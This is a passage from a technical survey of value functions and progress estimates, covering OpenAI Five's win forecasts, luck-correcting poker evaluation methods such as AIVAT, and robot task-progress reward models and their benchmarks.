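A search then worked backwards from the complete line-ups. On OpenAI Five's turn, it chose the hero that gave OpenAI Five the highest forecast chance of winning. On the opponents' turn, it assumed they would pick the hero that was worst for OpenAI Five. The method was fast only because the pool of heroes was small. The full game had 117 heroes at the time, which allows about 22 quadrillion match-ups, and Irpan expected that a larger pool would need a learned drafting method.

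In OpenAI Five's first game against OG, the world champions, in April 2019, its forecast chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first hero choice. OG's second and third choices raised it further, and their last two left it unchanged. Under this method, the forecast can rise only when the opponents choose a hero that the search rates as inferior, so OG's first choice was a mistake by the search's estimate.

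That judgment assumes that both teams will play their heroes as OpenAI Five would. The program gave a low rating to Earthshaker, which human players value more. Earthshaker's main ability, Fissure, raises a barrier across the ground, and the program had trouble with its geometry, so teams with Earthshaker won less often in training. OpenAI Five therefore had good reason to avoid the hero, but its rating was a poor basis for expecting a human team with Earthshaker to lose. Similarly, the search rated Riki, OG's fourth choice, as the best hero available, but Berner and colleagues note that humans play Riki very differently.

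Choosing the highest forecast also tends to select forecasts that are too high. If ten heroes were equally good and each estimate had a random error of two percentage points, the highest estimate would be about three points too high on average. This bias affects OpenAI Five's choices, and the human team's choices don't offset it because humans don't choose by the same estimates.

### Four forecasts in public

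On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five played three games against a team of strong players, four of whom had played professionally. The table gives the forecasts OpenAI (2018) published and the one from the OG match.

| Game | Forecast | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018, game 1 | 95% | After the draft | Won |
| August 2018, game 2 | 76.2% | After the draft | Won |
| August 2018, game 3 | 2.9% | Before play | Lost |
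| April 2019, OG game 1 | Above 95% | About minute 18 | Won |

The 2.9% forecast came after the audience deliberately chose a bad line-up for the program. Human observers thought the line-ups in the first game were about even.

The three August forecasts have an excellent Brier score of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. If they were correct, the chance of these three results was $0.95\times0.762\times0.971=70\%$. More cautious forecasts of 80%, 65% and 15% would have given the same results a 44% chance, so the results favour OpenAI Five's forecasts by a factor of only 1.6. The results are better evidence that the program could distinguish a good line-up from a bad one, since forecasts of 50% for every game would have given them a chance of only 12.5%.

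Each additional win would add only a little evidence that the forecasts were accurate. If the program's true chance of winning were 85% whenever it forecast 95%, it would still win 18 such games in a row more than 5% of the time.

During the third game, the forecast rose to 17% before the program lost. This is unremarkable because, by the same calculation as for blown leads, a correct forecast that starts at 2.9% and moves continuously reaches 17% in $2.9/17$, or about 17%, of games.

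The forecast against OG got more attention because it seemed to contradict the commentators. According to *The OpenAI Five*, the program posted in the game's chat that it estimated its chance of winning "to be above 95%". The crowd laughed, and one announcer called the game even. The Register (2019) reported that OG led by 19 kills to 16 at 18 minutes. OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said afterwards that he had thought the first game was theirs "for sure". But at about the 18-minute mark, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered its own heroes for an attack, and it won 20 minutes later.

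The win is only weak evidence that the commentators were wrong, because it was just 1.9 times as likely under a 95% forecast as under a 50% forecast. The commentators may also have been judging how two human teams would fare from that position. If OpenAI Five was better than people at turning a small advantage into a win, it could have had a 95% chance of winning from a position that would be even between human teams.

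### Forecasts from self-play against human opponents

The training labels came from games between OpenAI Five and current or past versions of itself, so they did not directly measure how it would fare against OG either. The input did not identify the opponent, so the opening forecast for a given pair of line-ups was the same against world champions and amateurs. Only events in the game could change it later.

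Rerun, a second program that OpenAI trained from scratch after the OG match, gives some evidence that the forecasts depended little on the strength of the program making them. OpenAI had successive versions of Rerun forecast the first OG game from its recording, and their forecasts converged towards those of the original program. Berner and colleagues present this as evidence of growing understanding, and it does show that the forecasts were not an accident of one training run. But Rerun went on to beat the original in more than 98% of games. A program that much stronger should presumably have had a better chance against OG from the same positions, yet its forecasts were similar. One would expect this if both programs were estimating the outcome of a game between equally strong teams.

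Such forecasts should be too low against weaker opponents and too high against stronger ones. The clearest evidence that they are too low against weaker opponents comes from a public trial in April 2019, in which OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, sometimes immediately after the draft, but it also won 99.0% of the rest. Before either team chose a hero, the program gave the team that starts in the lower left of the map only a 53% or 54% chance of winning, depending on which team chose first. Poor human drafts would have raised its forecasts somewhat before play began, but the forecasts could not reflect the humans' lack of skill until it showed in the game.

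There is weaker evidence of the opposite error, forecasts that were too high. In late August 2018, the program lost two games to top players at The International, the game's world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the program maintained "a good chance of winning" for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both. The forecasts may have been too high because these opponents were better than the program at the late game. But if a good chance means 70%, even a correct forecast could give the eventual loser that chance at some point in up to 43% of games, so two such losses are not very surprising.

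People can also change how they play once they know the program. N0tail thought OG would win at least one of five further games and, as Irpan reports, would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50. OG never got to play those games, but 29 teams beat the program in the public trial. A forecast learned from self-play would not account for such a new strategy, just as KataGo's did not account for the ring attack.

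Football models account for differences in team strength by including the point spread, and OpenAI could similarly have added a rating of the opponents. Data from the public trial would have been well suited to fitting and testing this correction. The 42 losses are too few to check the forecasts closely at every level of win probability, but enough to show how often the program recovered from positions where it forecast a 50% chance of winning or less.

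## Poker: using value estimates to measure skill with fewer hands

Scoring OpenAI Five's games by its self-play forecasts would have added the errors in those forecasts to the score. Poker researchers also use imperfect value estimates to score players, but they use them only to subtract luck from the actual result. When they do this correctly, errors in the estimates don't favour either side.

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns over up to five shared cards in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each one. A player can match a bet, raise it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. The rules fix the size of each bet in *limit* games, while players in *no-limit* games can bet as much as all their chips. Most of the research concerns the two-player game.

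### How noisy winnings are

Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, ran a match between two programs designed to be equally good. One always called and the other always raised, so nobody folded and each hand was a coin toss for seven small bets, the basic unit of limit poker. After 100,000 hands, one program was ahead by 0.026 small bets per hand, and its steadily growing lead looked like skill. But the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of 6.86 small bets, so the standard error of the average was $6.86/\sqrt{100{,}000}=0.022$, and the lead was only 1.2 standard errors.

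Results in no-limit poker are even noisier. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by more than 0.09 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Professionals consider 0.05 big blinds per hand a sizeable margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017, *AIVAT*).

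One remedy, borrowed from bridge, is to play the same cards twice with the seats reversed. People would remember the hands, so organisers put two players in separate rooms, and each plays one side of the same deal against the program. Claudico's match already used this method. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) calls the improvement modest.

Billings and Kan had earlier tried comparing each decision with the one that would be best if all the cards were face up. A player with the second-best hand should usually bet, even though the bet will lose money, but this method counts the bet as a mistake. A cautious player who folds doubtful hands early therefore scores better than an equally successful player who doesn't.

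### Subtracting the luck of the deal

A method that avoids this bias comes from Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*. Let $V$ be any estimate of a player's final winnings from each position, and let $k(e\mid h)$ be the known probability that card $e$ comes next in position $h$. The luck of that card is the estimated value after it, minus the average estimate over every card that could have come:

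$$L(h,e)=V(h,e)-\sum_{e'}k(e'\mid h)\,V(h,e')$$

The corrected result is the player's actual winnings $u$ minus the luck of every card in the hand:

$$\hat u=u-\sum_t L(h_t,e_t)$$

We can check what happens when $V$ is wrong using a deck of two cards, an ace and a two. A player wins 4 chips with the ace and loses 2 chips with the two, so the game is worth 1 chip on average.

| Estimated values (ace, two) | Luck (ace, two) | Corrected result (ace, two) | Average | Standard deviation |
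|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 4, −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct: 4, −2 | +3, −3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Far too high: 13, 9 | +2, −2 | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong way round: −2, 4 | −3, +3 | 7, −5 | 1 | 6 |

The average is right every time because the luck term averages zero over the deck for any $V$:

$$\sum_e k(e\mid h)\,L(h,e)=\sum_e k(e\mid h)\,V(h,e)-\sum_{e'}k(e'\mid h)\,V(h,e')=0$$

Poor estimates therefore make the measurement less precise but do not bias it. If the estimates for both cards are about ten chips too high, they still remove most of the noise, because only the difference between the two matters. If the two estimates are swapped, they double the noise.

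Statisticians call the luck term a *control variate*, a quantity with a known average that they subtract from a noisy measurement to make it more precise. If its correlation with the winnings is $\rho$, subtracting the best multiple of it reduces the standard deviation to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the original. A correlation of about 0.94 reduces the standard deviation to a third and the number of hands needed to a ninth.

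### Estimates from an expert and from past hands

Billings and Kan's DIVAT was the first tool of this kind for poker. It calculates $V$ by assuming that both players bet by a fixed rule, in proportion to the strength of their hands and without bluffing. This rule is a poor strategy, but the correction doesn't require $V$ to describe good play.

In one example, Alfred holds an ace and a king, and Betty a seven and a six. With one card left to deal, 40 of the 44 possible cards would win the hand for Alfred, but one of the other four comes. Alfred keeps betting what still looks like the best hand and loses 11 small bets in total. DIVAT still puts him 1.19 small bets ahead, because the last card caused the loss and Betty had put money into the pot while far behind.

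Zinkevich and colleagues tested DIVAT on a match between an expert and a program that the expert knew how to beat. DIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 5.5 to 2.0 small bets per hand. After 500 hands, the expert's advantage was statistically significant in the corrected results (p < 0.0001) but not in the winnings (p = 0.23). In the match between the two equal programs, DIVAT reduced the apparent edge from 0.026 to 0.0009 small bets per hand.

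DIVAT's betting rule works only for two-player limit poker. White and Bowling's *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* replaced it with MIVAT, which learns $V$ from past hands. MIVAT weights features such as the strength of each hand and the size of the pot to minimise the variance of the corrected results. It was trained on up to 450,000 hands and tested on others. In limit games between people and a program, the standard deviation was 2.39 small bets with MIVAT, 2.24 with DIVAT and 5.67 for the winnings alone. In games with no expert rule, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation by less, 23% in two-player no-limit poker and 18% in six-player limit poker.

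### Correcting for the program's own choices

Luck in poker comes from players' random choices as well as from the cards. A good player has to act unpredictably, so a program might bluff with a certain hand 30% of the time. It can then lose a large pot because it happened to bluff at the wrong moment. DIVAT and MIVAT do not remove the luck of these random choices from the result.

AIVAT, the method of Burch and colleagues, removes the luck in the program's own choices by treating them like cards dealt from a deck, since the program's developers know the probability of each choice. Suppose the program bluffs 30% of the time and checks 70% of the time, and that its estimated value against the opponent's actual cards is −5 after a bluff and −1 after a check. The average is $0.3\times(-5)+0.7\times(-1)=-2.2$. If the program bluffs, its luck is −2.8, so AIVAT adds 2.8 to its result. If it checks,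 its luck is +1.2, so AIVAT subtracts 1.2. These corrections also average zero. AIVAT doesn't correct for the opponent's choices unless the opponent's strategy is known.

AIVAT also builds on an idea from *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008). The opponent can't see the program's private cards, so they would have acted the same way if the program had held different cards and made the same bets. AIVAT therefore averages the result over all the hands the program could have held, weighted by how likely it was to hold each one and bet that way. If strong and weak hands are equally common, and the program bets with every strong hand and half of the weak ones, its hand is strong two-thirds of the time after a bet. If a strong hand would win 6 chips and a weak one would lose 6, AIVAT gives the program a score of $\tfrac23\times6-\tfrac13\times6=2$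 chips, whichever hand it held.

Burch and colleagues compared the methods on a million hands of no-limit poker that a program played against itself. The last column is calculated from the squared standard deviations.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, chips | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT with averaging over private hands | 16.07 | 38% |
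| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

AIVAT reduced the standard deviation to less than a third of its original value, so it needed only about a tenth of the data. It used crude value estimates from a simplified game that did not distinguish between most combinations of cards.

Experiments with Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, show that better estimates help more. With nearly perfect values, knowing one player's strategy reduced the standard deviation by 99.8%. The reduction fell to 75% when the opponent called or raised at random. Also correcting for that opponent's strategy raised the standard deviation from 1.44 to 1.78 chips, presumably because the values assumed a sensible opponent.

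### DeepStack against 33 professionals

AIVAT is best known for its use in evaluating DeepStack, a no-limit poker program that Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested against professionals from 17 countries. DeepStack already had a value function for choosing its bets. The value of a poker hand depends on how likely each player is to hold each possible hand after the betting so far, so a position has no single value. DeepStack's networks therefore take in those probabilities, the public cards and the pot size, and output a value for every private hand. Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks before the match on 11 million randomly generated situations.

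The professionals played 44,852 hands in late 2016. Win rates are measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses at a rate of 750.

| | Winnings | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack's win rate | 492 | 486 |
| 95% interval | ±220 | ±40 |
| Distance from zero, standard errors | Over 4 | Over 20 |

DeepStack's overall win was clear without correction, but AIVAT mattered more for individual matches. An interval of ±220 over all the hands implies roughly ±850 for a match of 3,000. The 11 professionals who finished their 3,000 hands lost an average of 394, so winnings alone could not have shown who was better in a typical match. Schmid reports AIVAT intervals of ±87 to ±212 for these players, narrow enough to show that DeepStack had beaten ten of the 11. The exception was Martin Sturc, who lost an estimated 70 ± 119.

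DeepStack's own value function helped to score its match, but this did not give it an unfair advantage. If the networks overrated DeepStack's positions, the error would have added noise without raising its expected score, as the inflated estimates did in the two-card game. Fairness also mattered to the professionals because AIVAT scores decided who won cash prizes of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. An unbiased score gave them no reason to change their play to suit the formula.

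AIVAT estimates only how much a program wins from the opponents it played, so it could miss a weakness like KataGo's. Moravčík and colleagues therefore also tested DeepStack against a program that could see its exact betting probabilities and searched for ways to exploit them. This opponent beat leading older programs by more than 3 big blinds per hand, but lost to DeepStack by more than 0.35 big blinds per hand. That is good evidence of progress, although a more thorough search might still find a weakness.

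### Choosing the value function after the match

AIVAT is provably unbiased with any value function, as long as researchers fix the function before they see the cards. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows that the method can fail badly otherwise.

In the two-card game, suppose the ace has already been dealt. Raising its estimated value by 2 chips raises the average estimate by 1, so the luck of the ace rises by 1 and the corrected result falls by 1. Someone who sets the estimates after seeing the card can therefore produce any corrected result. In no-limit poker, hardly any position occurs twice, so someone could do the same in every hand if the value function had a separate adjustable number for each position.

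Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this on 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus had played against professionals at six-player tables. They first adjusted the values to minimise the variance of the corrected results, as MIVAT does. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. The standard errors were small (0.025 big blinds for Pluribus), so these false results looked precise. Kim and Sandholm then adjusted the values to get the most statistically significant result in each direction, and found both a significant win and a significant loss for every player. Pluribus's result was 93 standard errors above zero with one value function and 95 below zero with another.

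They know of no published evaluation that made this mistake. DeepStack's networks were complete before its match, and White and Bowling tested MIVAT on separate hands. Researchers with only one set of hands can fit the values to nine-tenths of it, use them to correct the results of the remaining tenth, and repeat with a different tenth until they have corrected every hand. Kim and Sandholm did this in their second experiment.

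### Giving uncertain hands less weight

A value function may be reliable in common positions and little better than a guess in rare ones. Kim and Sandholm's second proposal is to carry this uncertainty through to the score of each hand. The corrected result is a weighted sum of value estimates plus a term $b$ that doesn't depend on them, so its uncertainty follows from theirs:

$$\hat u=b+\sum_h c_h V(h),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat u)=\sum_{h,h'}c_h c_{h'}\operatorname{Cov}\big(V(h),V(h')\big)$$

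Each hand then gets a weight of $1/\operatorname{Var}(\hat u)$ in the average. For example, if two hands have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the first gets 90% of the weight, and the standard error of their average falls from 1.58 with equal weights to 0.95.

Kim and Sandholm tried this on the Pluribus hands with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each estimate. Pluribus's strategy is not public, so they could correct only for the cards. The last row shows the original evaluation, by researchers who knew the strategy.

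| Method | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings | −70 | 88 |
| MIVAT, linear values | −98 | 85 |
| Gaussian process, equal weights | −25 | 99 |
| Gaussian process, weighted by certainty | −22 | 75 |
| AIVAT with Pluribus's strategy | 48 | 25 |

The weighting lowered the standard error from 99 to 75, so the same precision takes 43% fewer hands than with equal weights. But the model had learned from only 1,000 hands at a time, and its equally weighted corrections were noisier than no correction, so the saving compared with plain winnings is about 27%. Knowing Pluribus's strategy helped far more, because reducing the standard error from 75 to 25 would otherwise take nine times as many hands. The AIVAT estimate of 48 is still just under two standard errors above zero, which is much weaker evidence than DeepStack's.

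Unequal weights can also bring back the bias the correction was designed to avoid. If the estimates are least certain in large pots, a player who wins mainly large pots will score too low. For large samples, the bias is $\operatorname{Cov}(w,\hat u)/\mathbb{E}[w]$, where $w$ is a hand's weight. Kim and Sandholm estimate it at only 3 for the Gaussian process. They argue that it should be zero for this model and for two simpler ones, because each model's uncertainty depends on the position and not on the result. But the result also depends on the position, so the bias need not be zero. For both simpler models, weighting moved Pluribus's win rate from −80 to about 0, with an estimated bias of 80, while the standard error fell only from 83 to 74. Ten thousand hands are too few to measure the bias well, but the shift is large enough to justify reporting the equally weighted result too.

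### Correcting a result or replacing it

Stopping each hand early and recording the value estimate as its result would be simpler. This also removes the luck of the remaining cards, but any error in the estimate becomes part of the score. With the inflated values of 13 and 9 in the two-card game, the average score would be 11 chips instead of 1, however many hands the players played.

DeepStack uses its value function in both ways. When it chooses a bet, it looks only a few actions ahead and substitutes the networks' estimates for the rest of the hand. Moravčík and colleagues prove that if those estimates are wrong by less than $\epsilon$ and DeepStack runs $T$ rounds of calculation, then a perfect opponent can gain at most

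$$k_1\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. More calculation shrinks the second term but not the first, so errors in the values can permanently weaken DeepStack's play. (To play at normal speed, DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes, which the guarantee doesn't cover.) When AIVAT uses the same values to score a finished match, their errors only widen the interval.

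Correction needs a real result, so it can't score a task that never finishes. Substitution can score an unfinished task, but the score is only as accurate as the estimate. KataGo lost games to the ring attack after estimating its chance of winning at above 99%, so stopping those games at that point would have recorded them as wins.

### What poker has and most sports lack

The correction works because analysts know the exact probabilities in a shuffled deck. In football, they have to estimate the chance that a receiver will catch a given pass. In the two-card game, an analyst who wrongly believes that the ace comes 60% of the time would calculate the average of 13 and 9 as 11.4 instead of 11. The luck terms would then be +1.6 and −2.4, and the corrected results would average 1.4 chips instead of 1. Playing more hands would not remove this error. Wrong probabilities cause the same kind of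 drift in cricket's WPA.

Even perfect probabilities would not separate luck from skill in most sports. The chance of drawing a given card from a shuffled deck doesn't depend on the player's skill, but a good kicker makes a field goal more likely. To subtract a kicker's luck, the analyst must know that kicker's own success rate, which is part of what they want to measure.

AIVAT's larger gains also require at least one player whose strategy is known, but no coach or athlete can list the probability of every choice they might have made. Poker researchers have two other advantages. They can usually see every private card after a match, including those of players who folded, and Bowling and colleagues warn that their averaging method can become biased without this information. In DeepStack's match, both players also started every hand with the same number of chips, so each hand was a fresh sample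 of the same game.

Backgammon dice, like poker cards, have known probabilities, and White and Bowling suggest correcting for the random number generator in simulated robot soccer. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five chose their actions with probabilities their developers could record, so correcting for those choices was possible in principle. The benefit would have depended on how much of each result came from the program's random choices, because the human opponents' decisions would have remained uncorrected.

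## Robots: estimating progress on a task from video

A poker hand ends with a known number of chips, but when a robot folds a shirt, someone has to judge whether it is folded well enough. The robot also gets no measure of its progress while it folds. People have to reset the scene after each attempt, so a real robot can't learn from millions of results as OpenAI Five did. Researchers therefore train networks to estimate progress from camera images.

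### Three measures of a half-folded shirt

Suppose a robot has 200 seconds to take a shirt from a basket, flatten it, fold it and put it on a stack. After 80 seconds the shirt lies flat, but then the robot pulls a sleeve too hard and crumples it. The table gives made-up values for three measures of progress.

| Measure | Before the mistake | After the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing in time | 95% | 92% |
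| Time still needed, if it succeeds | 60 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Subgoals complete | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The number of completed subgoals halves, but the chance of success hardly changes because the robot has time to flatten the shirt again. All three measures can be correct, and they suit different decisions. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) recommends completion for accepting finished work, remaining time for scheduling, and the chance of success for deciding when to intervene.

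The chance of success is a value function, like a win probability. The expected remaining time is the negative of a value function whose reward is −1 per second. Both therefore depend on the robot's policy, but the number of completed subgoals depends only on the state of the shirt, so for a given state it is the same for every robot.

### Judging recorded actions by the time they save

The company Physical Intelligence combined the chance of success and the remaining time in a single value function. It used this function to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, define the reward as

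$$r_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{at the end of a successful attempt}\\-C_{\text{fail}}&\text{at the end of a failed attempt}\\-1&\text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large penalty. They then scale the values to lie between −1 and 0. Suppose that a failure counts as −1 and 200 seconds is the longest possible attempt. The shirt's value before the mistake is $-(0.95\times\tfrac{60}{200}+0.05)=-0.335$, and afterwards it is $-(0.92\times\tfrac{95}{200}+0.08)=-0.517$. Most of the drop comes from the lost time. The value alone can't distinguish slow from risky, because a certain success in 130 seconds and an even chance of success in 60 seconds are both worth −0.65.

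The value network learns from the actual number of steps left in each recorded attempt, without bootstrapped targets. The method then scores each recorded action by its advantage, which is the reward over the next few steps plus the change in value. If crumpling the shirt took five seconds, the advantage is $-0.025-0.517+0.335=-0.207$. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task get a "positive" label, and the others get a "negative" one. The policy learns to imitate both positive and negative actions, with the label as an extra input, so bad attempts remain useful as examples of what to avoid. When the policy controls the robot, it always receives the positive label. Human corrections always count as positive, which assumes that people correct the robot well.

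Amin and colleagues compared the result with the same pre-trained model after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. Successful completions per hour more than doubled for making a double espresso and for folding varied laundry, which they measured on button-up shirts. Failures on these tasks fell by about half. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. In another test, the robot often made the mistake of folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 practice attempts raised its success rate to 97%.

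The improvement comes from the practice data as well as the value function. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns against treating better policy performance as proof that a progress estimate is faithful. Robots trained on the same practice data with two other methods completed far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour, which supports the use of labels but is only weak evidence that the values are accurate.

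### Subgoals from a language model

In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) estimate progress with general-purpose models instead of training a new model on labelled attempts. Their robot searches simulated houses for objects and picks them up. A language model takes the instruction and a description of the rooms and objects, and lists the subgoals in order. At each step, a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, uses this list and the robot's last two views to produce a progress score $p_t$ between 0 and 1.

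The score is noisy, so the robot earns a reward only when it exceeds the highest score so far, $\hat p_t$:

$$\hat p_{t+1}=\max(\hat p_t,\,p_{t+1}),\qquad r_t=\hat p_{t+1}-\hat p_t$$

If the score moves back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6, the robot earns the extra 0.2 only once and loses nothing when the score drops. But one mistakenly high score can block later rewards. Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 because the model mistook another object for the target in the third image. The running maximum would stay at 0.9, and the robot would earn nothing for real progress until its score passed that level.

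Yong and colleagues therefore compare each score with the median of its neighbours, here 0.15, and set the score to zero if it exceeds the median by more than one divided by the number of subgoals. With four subgoals the limit is 0.25, so the false peak disappears and the rewards become 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0. The filter needs later images, so it can run only after the attempt ends.

The cleaned score trains only the value function, and only for the first 200,000 steps of a run that lasts up to 50 million. Querying the vision-language model throughout a 50-million-step run would take 250 times as many queries, which would be too slow and expensive. Stopping early also limits the harm from wrong scores, because later training corrects the value function using a large reward for success and a small one for *self-certainty*, which is higher when the policy concentrates its probability on a few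 actions.

The table shows success rates, with an efficiency score in brackets that gives less credit for slow successes. The last task uses instructions such as "find something I can sit on".

| Training signal | Fetch an object | Find an object | Find an object by its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 65.2% (54.7) | 85.0% (67.6) | 79.7% (70.6) |
| Success and progress initialisation | 68.0% (63.8) | 87.1% (77.5) | 89.0% (77.1) |
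| Success and self-certainty | 69.2% (60.4) | 86.7% (76.6) | 89.7% (76.5) |
| All three | 70.7% (63.2) | 87.6% (77.7) | 90.1% (78.2) |

Progress initialisation alone raised success by two to nine percentage points. Added to self-certainty, it raised success by only 0.4 to 1.5 points and efficiency by one to three. Yong and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Most of the improvement over the original imitation policy, which fetched the object only 14% of the time, came from reinforcement learning with the success reward alone.

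### When the robot loses ground

A reward based on the running maximum doesn't reflect setbacks. The rewards add up to the highest score in the attempt, so a robot that reaches 0.8 and ends at 0.3 still receives a total of 0.8. If the reward were the change in score, as in potential-based shaping, the total would be 0.3. With a running maximum, the robot isn't penalized for crumpling the shirt or rewarded for flattening it again.

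Setbacks are common in real attempts. Liang and colleagues labelled the state of the task throughout a collection of robot recordings, and more than half of the attempts lost progress at least once. This problem affects Yong and colleagues' method less because it uses the score so briefly. They could also remove isolated peaks but preserve lasting drops by keeping the median filter and dropping the running maximum. Their experiments do not include this version.

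In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested another way to steady a noisy estimate. Their network, REMORA, gives a probability for each level of progress. If an image could show either of two stages, the probabilities might peak at both 0.3 and 0.7, and an average of 0.5 would match neither stage. REMORA uses the peak closest to its previous estimate, even if that peak is lower.

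In a task of scanning and storing medicine bottles, 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes. Choosing the nearest peak instead of the median of the same probabilities reduced the average error from 6.0 to 3.3 percentage points. It did not reduce the error in a parcel-handling task, where only one of 196 test recordings contained a mistake.

### Labels that rise with the clock

The simplest training label for progress is the fraction of the recording that has elapsed. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, point out that some shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so a newly flattened shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8. In their method, people mark the stages of each recording, and each stage is assigned its average share of the total time. If flattening ends 40% of the way through on average, a newly flattened shirt always gets 0.4.

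The resulting model, SARM, correctly classified 35 of 36 robot attempts, of which 12 were successful, 12 partly successful and 12 failed. ReWiND, an earlier model that learns from elapsed time and reversed videos, got 27 right. Another model, VLC, learns to give later frames higher scores. It recognised all 12 successes but misclassified the other 24 attempts, so a test on successes alone would have shown no errors.

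Chen and colleagues then used SARM to give more weight to the parts of human demonstrations that made progress. The resulting policy folded a crumpled T-shirt in 67% of attempts, while plain imitation never succeeded.

SARM's original labels still rise throughout each recording, because Chen and colleagues excluded recordings with serious mistakes. The model's only training examples of falling progress were recordings played backwards, and a bottle slipping from a gripper doesn't look like a successful grasp in reverse. Wang, Niu and colleagues therefore collected 3,156 recordings, 263 of which contain mistakes, and marked the mistakes frame by frame. Their labels fall during a mistake, but no faster than they were rising before it, so a one-second mistake lowers the label by at most one second's normal progress, however much work it undoes. Every recording also ends in success, so none shows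 a permanent failure.

With these labels, SARM's average error on the bottle task was 3.5 percentage points, close to REMORA's 3.3. SARM ranked the frames more accurately, but its estimates were much less smooth.

Time-to-completion values have a related problem. In any one successful recording, the time remaining falls steadily even during a mistake, because the count already includes the recovery. A correct value should drop at the mistake, since a robot takes longer on average to finish with a crumpled shirt than with a flat one. But the network needs enough similar recordings to learn that average. Amin and colleagues pre-trained their network on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and show examples in which the value drops at mistakes.

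In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) built their own version of this value function with only 30 recordings per task. It gave a higher value to the robot's position just before a mistake than to the position where the correction began in only 30% of comparisons. They then marked when each correction began and trained the value to be lower there than shortly before or after, which raised the share to 74%.

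That test closely matches the training rule, so the value functions' effect on policies is better evidence. Qin and colleagues used each value function to weight the same demonstrations, then tested the resulting policies 20 times on each of four tasks.

| Training method | Folding a towel | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 50% | 41% |
| Weighted by time-to-completion values | 65% | 63% |
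| Weighted by values with correction labels | 80% | 80% |

The correction labels added 14 successes in 80 attempts, about 2.5 standard errors. The three extra successes with the towel could easily be chance.

### Testing the estimates on failed attempts

Liang and colleagues' benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, contains 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks under the control of learned policies. Its progress labels rise when the robot meets one of the task's conditions and fall when a condition it had met no longer holds. The table shows results for six of the 27 evaluators and for a control that outputs only elapsed time, without using the video.

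The order correlation measures how steadily scores rise during successful attempts. The last column gives the share of 34 failures that scored at least as high as the median success on the same task. In these failures, the robot made plausible movements without the required effect, or broke a condition such as where to put an object.

| Evaluator | Order correlation | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real | Failures scored like successes |
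|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.00 | 0% | – | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 24% | 70% | 12% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 47% | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 24% | 74% | 6% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 26% | 18% | 9% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 27% | 28% | 50% |
| TOPReward | 0.38 | 50% | 11% | 56% |

The control gets a perfect order correlation without detecting any setbacks, so the correlation is poor evidence that an evaluator understands the task. Setbacks make up 9.8% of the changes in RRM-Bench-1K, so random reports of setbacks would be right about 9.8% of the time, and TOPReward's reports are hardly more reliable. *RoboValue* (2026), another benchmark, found that estimates can track forward progress well but detect setbacks poorly.

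The low detection rates partly reflect how the benchmark defines a setback. Under its labels, a robot gets temporary credit while it is trying something and loses that credit if the try fails. These losses make up half of all setbacks, and an evaluator that never gave the credit would be marked wrong for not withdrawing it. Robometer did better when the robot lost something it had already achieved, detecting 55% of those setbacks, though the benchmark's 66 examples come from only seven attempts. This result fits the examples in *Robometer* (2026), where estimated progress falls sharply after a robot drops or spills something.

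Putting an object in the wrong place is harder to detect because it looks like progress to anyone who doesn't check the instruction. When general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol scored whole videos, they detected at most 6% of the 54 setbacks that followed such a mistake.

Final scores are more useful for choosing good recordings. The 10% of attempts that Robometer scored highest were all complete successes, compared with 47% of attempts chosen at random. A robot that learns from a reward at every step also needs accurate intermediate scores.

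### What the camera can't see

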